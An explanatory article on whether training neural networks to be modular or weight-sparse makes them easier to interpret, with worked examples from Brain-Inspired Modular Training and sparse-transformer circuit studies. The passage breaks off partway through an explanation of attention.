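# Does training a neural network to be modular make it easier to interpret?

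## What it means to impose modularity, and what "easier to interpret" can mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Reading those numbers rarely reveals how the network arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to explain how it does. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that a person can follow step by step.

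Most interpretability work analyses networks after they have been trained. In a smaller body of work, researchers constrain the network during training so that it splits into visible modules, keeps its wiring short, or ends up with very few connections, hoping that this will make it easier to understand. The idea comes from engineering. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, argued that people can inspect a modular system one module at a time and then combine what they learn to understand the whole. But several quite different constraints are called modularity, and "easier to interpret" can mean at least four things.

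### Units, features and circuits

A network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. On any input, each unit has a number called its activation. A weight is the strength of the connection from one unit to another. If a unit has activation 3 and the connection has weight 2, the unit contributes 6 to the receiving unit. The receiving unit adds up the contributions it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. In a dense network, the ordinary kind, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so almost every unit in one layer affects almost every unit in the next.

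A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations. In a layer with two units, the activations mark a point in a plane, and "snout" might correspond to a move along one axis or along a diagonal. If the snout direction lines up with one unit's axis, and no other feature affects that unit, the unit is monosemantic, meaning it is active only for snouts. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, such as snouts and car doors. Elhage and colleagues remarked that monosemantic units seemed rare in large language models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) found a similar scarcity among single weights in two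 small dense language models, where fewer than 2% of the sampled weights had a short description that reliably held up on new text.

A circuit is the subset of units and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. One example is the small group of units that lets a code-writing model close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

Researchers check what a part of a network does by ablating it, which means replacing its activity with zero or with its average and seeing what changes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ablate individual weights. They set one weight to zero, run the same text through the original and altered models, and note where the predictions differ. For one weight in a model trained on simple stories, the differences clustered around words such as "called" and "shouted", so that weight apparently matters near verbs of speech.

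### Polysemantic units and superposition

Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Polysemanticity is the observation that a single unit responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one unit. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the unit's activation is the first minus the second:

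$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

An activation of 1 then means that the first feature is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. Two ReLUs, one applied to $h$ and one to $-h$, recover both features correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and both are read as absent. If each feature appears independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, and the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Reserving the unit for one feature and treating the other as always absent gives an expected error of $p$. When $p = 0.01$, sharing the unit gives an error of 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for reserving it. Superposition therefore gives much lower error when features are rare, and the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained did adopt similar arrangements as features became rarer.

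Now take two features and two units, with one feature on each unit, and rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. The activations become

$$u_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both units now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two feature directions are still at right angles, the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back recovers each one exactly. Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe a mechanism, from 2024 work by Lecomte and others, in which the random starting weights happen to push several features towards the same unit and training keeps them there, even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

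A rotation can undo the 45-degree case, but it can't give every feature its own unit when there are more features than units. Grouping units into modules does not by itself change the number of features or units, so a module can also contain superposed features.

### Ways of imposing structure

A module is a group of units with strong connections inside the group and weak or no connections to the rest of the network. Modularity is imposed when a training penalty, a wiring constraint or the architecture produces it. Structure can also emerge without being imposed. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared circuits across 46 tasks in ordinary language models. They found that tasks which draw on the same brain network in humans tend to use overlapping neurons in the models. This finding is about which units do which tasks,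 and nobody trained the models to have that organisation.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which gives every unit a position in space and, during training, penalises each connection by the size of its weight times its length. Strongly connected units therefore tend to end up close together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a network learns to make decisions from rewards.

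A second method, from *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), assigns units to modules in advance and penalises weights between modules, without using geometry.

Forcing most weights to zero is a blunter constraint. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

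Routing works on the inputs instead of the weights. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Developers mostly adopt this design to make large models cheaper to run, but *RouterInterp* (2026) treats it as a form of enforced modularity. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) does something similar inside a single layer. It divides the layer's units into blocks and, for each input, keeps only the block with the strongest response.

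Finally, a designer can build named modules by hand, deciding beforehand, for example, that one part should find objects and another should count them. The language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach. Just before the output layer, a concept module rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder.

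### Measuring modularity

Golechha and colleagues measure modularity with a quantity they call clusterability: the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside modules rather than between them. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight between input unit $i$ and output unit $j$, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \, \mathbb{I}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

where $\mathbb{I}_{ij}$ is 1 if the two units belong to the same module and 0 otherwise. Take a layer with four input units (rows) and four output units (columns), and let the first two of each form module A and the last two module B:

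$$W = \left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 3 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 0 & 2 \\ \hline 0 & 1 & 2 & 3 \\ -2 & 0 & 3 & 0 \end{array}\right)$$

The squared weights inside module A sum to 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 18, and those inside module B to 4 + 9 + 9 + 0 = 22. The two off-diagonal blocks, which hold the connections between modules, contribute 5 each, so $C$ = 40/50 = 0.8. Shrinking the two strongest crossing weights from size 2 to size 1 reduces the crossing total from 10 to 4 and raises $C$ to 40/44, or about 0.91. Because the weights are squared, a few strong connections between modules lower $C$ more than many faint ones.

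A random arrangement into $k$ modules of equal size scores about $1/k$, so the baseline for two modules is 0.5. The best two-module grouping that Golechha and colleagues found in an image classifier trained in the ordinary way scored only about 0.6.

Filan and colleagues had earlier used "clusterability" for a different measure, the normalised cut. For each module, it divides the weight that leaves the module by the total weight attached to the module's units, then adds up the results, so a low value means a more modular network. They found in 2021 that trained networks were often more modular than copies with the same weights shuffled. This is compatible with the later figure of 0.6, because an ordinary network can be more modular than chance and still be far from separable. Both measures are calculated from the weights alone, without the data or the units' responses, so they can show that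 a network's wiring is modular but not that its modules have distinct functions.

The formula also shows why weight sparsity, where most weights are zero, is not the same as modularity. Suppose input 1 connects to outputs 1 and 2, input 2 to outputs 2 and 3, input 3 to outputs 3 and 4, and input 4 to outputs 4 and 1, all with weight 1. Half of the sixteen possible connections are missing, but the other eight form a closed ring through all eight units. Any division into two groups cuts that ring at least twice, so $C$ cannot exceed 6/8. If the eight connections instead join inputs 1 and 2 to outputs 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 to outputs 3 and 4, $C$ is 1. Liu and colleagues found this in practice when they trained a small network with a penalty on the size of its weights but not on distance, and got a reasonably sparse network that was not modular.

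A network can also be modular without having sparse weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call a mixture of experts "weight-dense" because almost all of its weights are nonzero. Weight sparsity is still relevant here because it serves the same purpose as modularity, and because some of the most complete explanations of language-model behaviour so far come from weight-sparse models.

### Four meanings of "easier to interpret"

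In the most modest sense, a network is easier to interpret if the circuit it uses for a task is smaller, because a researcher who wants to understand how it performs the task has to find that circuit and then study it. Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size on a standard dataset of small photographs by removing every connection that did not help the network recognise a given class. The circuits left in the ordinary network had about 61% more parameters, on average, than those in the network trained to be modular. Even a circuit with ten connections can be hard to understand, however, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, who also use circuit size as their main measure, concede that it is only a proxy for interpretability.

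"Easier to interpret" can also mean that the modules are specialised, which is the degree to which each does an identifiable part of the task that the others do not. Researchers can test this by ablation, switching off one module to see whether a skill depends on it, and switching off all the others to see whether that module is enough by itself. If a module passes both tests for recognising trucks, it is reasonable to call it the truck module. But researchers also have to run the same tests on arbitrary groups of units in an ordinary network, because those may pass too.

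In a third sense of "easier to interpret", each unit has a single meaning, so a reader can label it once and rely on the label everywhere. A unit that seems to detect one thing on the examples a researcher picked may respond to something else in the rest of the data, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test each description on text that wasn't used to write it. They acknowledge that even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters.

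The most demanding meaning of "easier to interpret" is that researchers can describe a mechanism that predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest level is the claim that some information is present in the activations, which doesn't show whether the network uses it. At a higher level, intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. At the highest, the explanation predicts results it was not fitted to. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this for one circuit, which estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging over the preceding text. They predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes, and the tests confirmed this. Such experiments directly test faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the trained network computes.

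A method can achieve one of these without the others. The modular networks of Golechha and colleagues had smaller circuits, but their modules were no more specialised than groups of units in ordinary networks. Hand-built modules can also fail to perform the functions they were designed for. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, found that the intermediate outputs of such modules differed from what their intended functions called for. Extra supervision during training brought the outputs much closer, with little loss of accuracy. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in a survey of such designs called *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, note more generally that sparsity and modularity are proxies, and that units in a sparse network may still lack a clear meaning. He, Achterberg and colleagues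 (2024) recall an older example from neuroscience. Biologists mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

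## Small networks whose whole computation could be written down

The best evidence for imposed modularity comes from networks so small that a person can write out everything they compute. In 2023 Liu and colleagues trained such networks with Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT) on problems with known answers: arithmetic formulas, a simple classification task and two algebra exercises. For some of these problems, they could draw the trained network on one page, see its parts and replace it with an equation a few lines long.

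### How Brain-Inspired Modular Training works

In an ordinary network, the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same function and the usual training penalties stay the same. In a brain, position matters because long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals. Liu and colleagues suspected that brains are modular because of these disadvantages, so they trained networks with a penalty on long connections.

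In BIMT, the units of a layer sit at even spacing along a line of width $A$, and neighbouring layers are a distance $y_*$ apart. The length of a connection is the sideways distance plus the distance between layers:

$$d = |x_{\text{from}} - x_{\text{to}}| + y_*$$

Training then minimises the prediction error plus a wiring cost:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \left( \sum d\,|w| + \sum y_*\,|b| \right)$$

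Here $w$ is a weight, $b$ is a bias (a constant that a unit adds to its total), and $\lambda$ sets how much the wiring matters relative to accuracy. Suppose a layer has four units at positions 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the next layer's units have the same positions, and $y_*$ is 0.5. A weight of size 2 from the leftmost unit to the rightmost one has length 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and a wiring penalty of 4. The same weight between two units at the same position has length 0.5 and a penalty of 1.

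The penalty alone often leaves long connections in place. Training adjusts weights in small steps, and if the network relies on a long connection, shrinking it hurts accuracy before a shorter replacement has grown. So every $S$ steps (200 in these experiments), the algorithm ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. It then swaps each of the top few with the unit in the same layer that would lower the penalty most, if any swap would lower it. The units keep their connections when they move, so the network's outputs don't change. In the example above, moving the rightmost unit to the left end would cut the penalty on that connection from 4 to 1.

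Setting $A = 0$ removes the pressure toward locality. All the units in a layer then sit at the same point, every connection has length $y_*$, and the wiring cost becomes an ordinary L1 penalty (a constant times the sum of the absolute weights), which encourages only sparsity. Setting $S$ to infinity turns off the swaps.

For the formulas, Liu and colleagues kept $\lambda$ low for 5,000 steps, raised it tenfold for the next 10,000 and lowered it again for the last 5,000. Presumably this lets the network fit the data, lose most of its connections and then recover some accuracy.

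### Formulas that came apart into modules

One network had four inputs and two outputs to predict:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

The outputs have no inputs in common. Without being given the grouping of inputs, the network split during training into two parallel modules with no visible connection between them. One used only $x_2$ and $x_4$, and the other used only $x_1$ and $x_3$.

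In a second task the outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. Three separate modules would have had to compute $x_1^2$ three times. The network instead computed each square once, in the only three active units of its second hidden layer, and the outputs shared them. A third network learned the distance formula

$$y = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$$

which requires the sum under the square root before the root itself. In the third hidden layer, Liu and colleagues found a single active unit, whose activation closely tracked that sum. When they plotted the network's output against this unit, the points followed a square-root curve.

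So the drawings showed which inputs interact, which results the network reuses and in what order it works. So few connections were left that Liu and colleagues could go further and read off how the units produce each function. These networks use an activation function called SiLU in place of the ReLU:

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

For large positive inputs SiLU is almost equal to its input, for large negative inputs it is almost zero, and in between it bends smoothly. The first network used that bend to compute a square:

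$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,s(1.53x)$$

When $z$ is small, $s(z)$ is close to $z/2 + z^2/4$, so the second term is roughly $1.41x + 1.08x^2$. The first term, $-1.33x$, cancels most of the linear part and leaves about $0.08x + 1.08x^2$.

The network for the second task arrived at a different way of squaring a number:

$$x^2 \approx 0.35\,s\big(1.41\,s(2.64x) + 1.99\,s(-1.80x + 0.05)\big)$$

Here one inner unit handles positive inputs, the other handles negative ones, and the outer unit smooths the point where they meet. Evaluating both expressions gives the following values.

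| $x$ | True square | First network's expression | Second network's expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 (outside the training range) | 4 | 2.72 | 2.52 |

The label "this part squares its input" is fair for both, but the equations explain more. The first expression gives 0.98 at 1 but 0.83 at −1, and the leftover $0.08x$ accounts for the whole difference. The equations also show that neither network has learned squaring in general. SiLU is nearly straight far from zero, so both expressions become nearly straight there too, while the true square keeps curving upwards. Liu and colleagues offer the expressions only for inputs between −1 and 1, the range they trained on.

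We can't tell from the equation why the first coefficient is −1.33, when about −1.41 would have cancelled the tilt. The reason may be that the penalty favours small weights, or that training happened to stop there. The straight-line term is also a simplification. An ordinary fully connected network has no connection that bypasses its hidden units, so $-1.33x$ presumably summarises one or more units operating where SiLU is nearly straight.

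The other recovered expressions are similar in quality. The sine expression gives 1.05 at $x = 0.5$, where the true value is 1, but 0.30 at $x = 1$, where the true value is 0. The cube expression has two branches, one that rises for large positive inputs and one that falls for large negative inputs, and they cancel almost exactly at zero.

Liu and colleagues showed that these sparse networks still worked by comparing their predictions with the target formulas, and the fit was good. Testing whether a written equation is faithful to the network requires comparing the equation with the network itself. For example, the equation for the square gives about 0.83 at −1, where the correct value is 1. If the network also gives about 0.83 there, the equation has captured the network's mistakes as well as its successes, which is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement with the known formula.

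### A classifier in one equation

The two-moons task is a standard toy problem in which points in a plane form two interlocking crescents and the network has to tell which crescent a point belongs to. BIMT reduced the network to six useful hidden units. Liu and colleagues wrote the result as one equation, which is easier to read with its parts named:

$$u = s(1.44x_2 + 1.43)$$

$$v = 1.72\,s(1.34x_1) - 2.47\,s(-3.29x_1 - 0.17) + 1.99\,s(2.32x_1 - 2.07)$$

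$$\text{score} = 5.16u - 6.36\,s(v - 0.86u)$$

The probability of the first class is $e^{\text{score}} / (1 + e^{\text{score}})$, so a positive score means the first class is more likely. The vertical coordinate $x_2$ affects the score only through $u$, which raises it. The horizontal coordinate $x_1$ affects the score only through $v$, which is a bent curve made from three units and mostly lowers the score. The boundary between the classes lies where the two effects balance.

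Liu and colleagues also set each remaining weight to zero in turn and redrew the boundary. Every removal could cause misclassifications, which shows that the network has no unnecessary weights. The redrawn boundaries show how each weight contributes to the boundary's shape.

A person can hold this equation in mind, vary one term and predict what will happen to the boundary. Any neural network can be written as an equation, but a dense one with a million weights would be too long to use this way. This network is understandable mostly because it is small. Modularity contributes mainly by keeping the two coordinates apart until the last step.

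### Nine units for twenty-four permutations

Four objects can be reordered in 24 ways, called permutations. The next network received two of these permutations and had to output the one that results from performing them one after the other. It represented each permutation as an embedding, a learned list of 32 numbers. After training with BIMT, only nine of the 32 positions were still active.

The number nine may be significant because each permutation can be represented by a 3×3 matrix, which has nine entries. The matrix describes a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron whose four corners represent the objects. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had proposed earlier in 2023 that ordinary networks solve such tasks by this kind of matrix multiplication, and Liu and colleagues took the match as support for the proposal.

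However, their own follow-up test showed that the nine units are not a linear copy of the standard representation. They searched for a linear transformation that would turn the nine matrix entries into the nine learned numbers, and measured the squared error as a share of the embedding's total squared size, so 0 would be a perfect fit. The lowest error was 0.56, and all 100 random starts of the search reached it.

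One of the nine units is +1 for even permutations (those made from an even number of two-object swaps) and −1 for odd ones. This sign is the determinant of the 3×3 matrix, which involves multiplying entries together, so no weighted sum of the entries reproduces it. The other eight units are zero for some permutations and close to +1 or −1 for the rest. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network combines several representations into a sparser one. By their measure, the learned table of 9 × 24 = 216 numbers has an effective size of about 80, compared with 108 to 153 for three versions of the tetrahedral representation. A smaller size is expected when training penalises every nonzero number.

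They also noticed that the eight units follow subgroups and cosets. A coset is a family of related permutations, such as all those that put object 4 in first place. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network can use cosets by studying ordinary networks with one hidden layer, trained on permutations of five and six objects. In their account, a hidden unit adds one number that depends on the coset of the first permutation and another that depends on the coset of the second. Training tunes these numbers so that they add up to zero exactly when the combined permutation falls in a particular coset, for example the one that sends object 1 to position 5. A unit at zero therefore shows that the combined permutation is in that unit's coset, and enough such units together identify a single permutation.

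Stander and colleagues tested some odd predictions of this account on 128 networks. A ReLU outputs zero both when its inputs cancel and when their sum is negative, so a single unit's output can't always distinguish the two cases. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should therefore help, even though the networks never trained with it. When they made this change, accuracy was 100% and the error fell. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution should ruin the cancellation, and accuracy dropped to 0%. Reversing both signs should change nothing, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

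Stander and colleagues found no indication that their networks used matrix multiplication, apart from the even-odd sign, and argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. Cosets therefore seem the better explanation for the 24-permutation network too, but this is still a guess because Liu and colleagues analysed the embedding and did not trace how the later layers combine the nine numbers.

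### Three modules that need each other

The last of these tasks is addition on a clock with 59 hours, so that 58 + 3 = 2. BIMT produced a tree-shaped network with three separate modules. In two of them, the embeddings of the 59 numbers form a circle, and in the third they form a bow tie in three dimensions. Earlier researchers had found circles in ordinary networks only after statistically processing the activations, but here the circles lined up with individual units and were visible directly.

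When Liu and colleagues removed one module from the network, its accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Guessing would score about 2%.

Their comparison to a majority vote is loose. If three competent voters choose an answer and one leaves, the other two will usually still agree on it. Here, with one module removed, the other two are usually wrong, so each module must be supplying evidence that the others lack.

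Work on ordinary networks suggests what that evidence is. As *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises it, such networks give each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the number of hours and each $k$ is a frequency, meaning one way of arranging the numbers around a circle. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

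One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect. But with $p = 59$ and $k = 1$, the correct answer scores 1 and the neighbouring answers score 0.994, so even a tiny error can make the network choose a wrong one. Another frequency has the same problem, but with different neighbours. If the network adds frequencies 1 and 8, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.68. The margin grows from 0.006 to 0.32 because wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one on one circle score lower on the other.

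The arithmetic inside real networks is far from perfect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived what a single hidden unit contributes in an ordinary two-layer network. Besides the useful cosine, it adds two unwanted terms that depend on the unit's phase, its starting point on the circle. These cancel only when many units with evenly spread phases share a frequency. The useful cosine also comes multiplied by

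$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a - b)}{p}\right)$$

which nearly vanishes when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. When they are 29 apart on the 59-hour clock, frequency 1 keeps less than a thousandth of its signal, while frequency 8 keeps about 95%. For those inputs, a module built on frequency 1 is almost silent and the answer has to come from elsewhere.

Modules can therefore have no connections between them and still fail alone, because each adds its scores at the output and only the total reliably picks out the right answer. A wiring diagram shows where the modules exchange signals, but not whether any one of them has enough information to answer. This explanation applies to the BIMT network partly by analogy, because its architecture differs from the one He and colleagues analysed and nobody has derived what the bow tie contributes.

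### What counts as a full explanation

A full mechanistic explanation should follow the computation from input to output, reproduce the network's behavior, including its errors, and predict what happens when someone changes the network or its inputs. The two-moons classifier comes closest to this among the BIMT results. Its equation covers the whole network, and Liu and colleagues tested every weight. The formula networks are nearly as good, although comparing the equations directly with the networks would strengthen the case. Liu and colleagues also located a real intermediate step in the distance network.

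Liu and colleagues did not write down the whole computation of the permutation or modular-addition networks. They described the permutation network's embedding but not the rest of its computation. They found three modules in the modular-addition network and showed that it needs all of them, but did not write down how each works. They also gave no equation for their handwritten-digit classifier or for a small transformer that infers a slope from an example, though BIMT made the active units in both easy to find.

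*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, which is to turn an explanation into a formal proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. For a small network, running it on every possible input proves this without any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof with a guarantee that is still close to the true accuracy. These two aims conflict, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, so the best explanation gives the tightest guarantee for a given length of proof.

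Leftover errors matter a lot under this standard. In the case study in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, errors with no recognisable structure compounded through the network and weakened the guarantees. A proof would have to bound the error in the expression for $x^2$, even though it looks harmless in a table, along with every other error like it.

Some claims to have fully explained a network have already failed this kind of test. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) re-examined networks that combine permutations and found that both the matrix account and the coset account had left much of the internal structure unexplained. Its own account yielded accuracy guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without guarantees turned out not to work in the way it proposed, so the test also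 identified cases where the account was wrong.

These studies used ordinary networks, as did He and colleagues' work on modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also gives what it calls a complete description of an ordinary recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step and carries a memory forward) doing modular addition. For algebra tasks like these, BIMT made the parts quicker to find, but the fullest explanations have come from researchers who imposed no modular structure and did more mathematics.

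### Later uses of the method

The most direct extension of BIMT was to recurrent networks, in *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023). The researchers placed 400 hidden units on a 20-by-20 grid and trained them on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. About 100 units mattered after training, and the researchers grouped these by how much their activity varied in each task. Units in the same group were much closer together than when the positions of the important units were shuffled, which the researchers did 10,000 times. A network trained with the plain L1 penalty showed no such difference. The result held for a harder set of 84 tasks. Units with similar roles therefore gathered together, but the researchers did not write out the algorithm for any task.

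The reinforcement-learning networks in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* are a similar case. They learned to move around small grids, and separate modules came to control movement along different axes. The researchers identified what each module did, but not how it reached its decisions. The same study shows that a partial explanation can be useful. A sparse network trained to play the video game Pong kept strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the network had learned to rely on the opponent's position, a strategy that would fail against an opponent that played differently. When the researchers removed that input and retrained the network, performance dropped only slightly.

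Full formulas also appear in work on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, where every connection carries a learned curve instead of a single weight and the units mostly add their inputs. A person can often recognise such a curve as a parabola or a sine. *KAN 2.0* (2024) uses the swapping step from BIMT to tidy the layout. In one test, the network received nine yes-or-no inputs in three groups of three and had to find the majority in each group, then the majority of the three results. The Kolmogorov-Arnold network showed this structure before any swapping, while an ordinary network's overall structure was still unclear after swapping.

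The same study recovered formulas from physics. For a pendulum, a network that started from the standard expression for kinetic energy learned a second curve for the potential energy. An automatic search matched that curve to $1 - \cos q$, where $q$ is the angle. For a particle moving close to the speed of light, the search found the potential energy but missed the kinetic energy, because that formula nests one simple function inside another. The researchers then set the inner function to a square by hand and trained only the outer one.

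Even an exact formula can take some work to understand. One of these networks learned to multiply two numbers using only addition and curves, and at first it was unclear what it was doing. It turned out to be using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

When the researchers gave the network a unit that could multiply, the network used it and the puzzle disappeared. These explanations are complete, at least for functions simple enough to have short formulas, but they depend more on the readable curves than on separated modules.

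Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), a group that included Liu and Tegmark, also tried to automate the last step, from network to written algorithm. In *Opening the AI black box*, they trained recurrent networks on 62 small algorithmic tasks. Their program translates a network's internal states into whole numbers, treats the network as a machine that steps from one state to the next, and searches for a formula that describes the steps. The output is Python code, which anyone can run alongside the network to check whether the two agree. The program solved 32 of the 62 tasks, working from the networks' internal states rather than a picture of their wiring.

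## Complete circuits in weight-sparse language models

Most of the networks that researchers have fully explained performed one small task. A language model learns many regularities at once, so explaining one of them requires first finding the weights involved. The best evidence that imposed structure helps with this comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who published their weight-sparse language models in November 2025. They traced one behaviour through just nine connections, and they used their explanation of another to correctly predict two kinds of mistake the model would make.

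### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and they learn to predict the next token of Python code. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is called a channel, and most of these models have 2,048 channels. Each layer in turn reads from the channels and adds its results back. MLP layers consist of neurons that work on one token at a time. The other layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

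Training is standard except that, after each update, all but the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, are set to zero. For example, if an update produces the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 and only two are kept, the last two become zero. Zeroed weights can become nonzero again, because the next update applies to them too, and any that are then among the largest are kept. The fraction of weights kept starts at 100% and falls steadily, usually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

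Gao and colleagues also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at once in most parts of the network. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working altogether. They left one part dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is large but easy to understand, and without it the sparse weights would have to store the same information.

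The researchers set the number of nonzero weights separately from the size of the model, so they could add neurons and channels without adding connections, leaving each neuron with fewer connections on average. Making a model of fixed size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions of code worse. When they enlarged the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved.

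### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues defined them as nodes connected by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges. These nodes are much smaller than those in many earlier studies, which treated a whole attention head as one node.

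The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model has to continue a line with "in" if it starts with "for" and with a colon if it starts with "while". Others involve indentation, swapping two variables, or choosing whether to open a file for reading or writing based on its name.

For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform it. Every node has a switch, and turning it off ablates the node by fixing its value at the average over the training data. The algorithm leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only the switches, minimising a combination of the task error and the number of nodes left on. The same switch settings apply to every prompt and token, so the remaining nodes have to work for the whole task.

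The usual target was a loss of 0.15. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86%.

Freezing nodes at their average affects which nodes the circuit includes. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces a node's activation with its value on a partner prompt that has the opposite answer. Suppose both prompts use a variable called "current" and differ only in its type. The nodes that carry the name have the same values in both prompts, so swapping them changes nothing and they look irrelevant, even though the model needs the name to find the type. Averaging over all the training data removes the name too, so the circuit has to include those nodes. Gao and colleagues found that activation patching made good scores easier to get but gave less satisfying circuits.

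They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, and this held across the range of target losses they tried.

Two tests suggest that the circuits are responsible for the model's performance on the task. When the researchers froze every node outside the circuit, the model still performed the task, so the circuit is sufficient. That result partly follows from the method, because the algorithm kept only sets of nodes that passed this test. In the reverse test, which depends less on how the circuits were selected, the researchers froze only the circuit's nodes and performance collapsed, so the circuit is also necessary. The researchers also examined some circuits by hand to find out whether a person could understand them.

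### Closing a string

The simplest of these circuits matches a string's closing quotation mark to its opening one. In a line such as print("hello"), the tokeniser treats the opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it as one token. The model has to find that earlier token and close the string with the same kind of quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues drew the entire circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Information about the opening token enters through residual channels 205 and 207. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), one channel encodes single quotation marks and the other encodes double ones. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels, one detecting single marks and the other detecting double marks.

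The neurons write to two further channels. Channel 985 is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it indicates that a string has opened here. Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

The remaining steps take place in one attention head in layer 10. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$ and add up to 1. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

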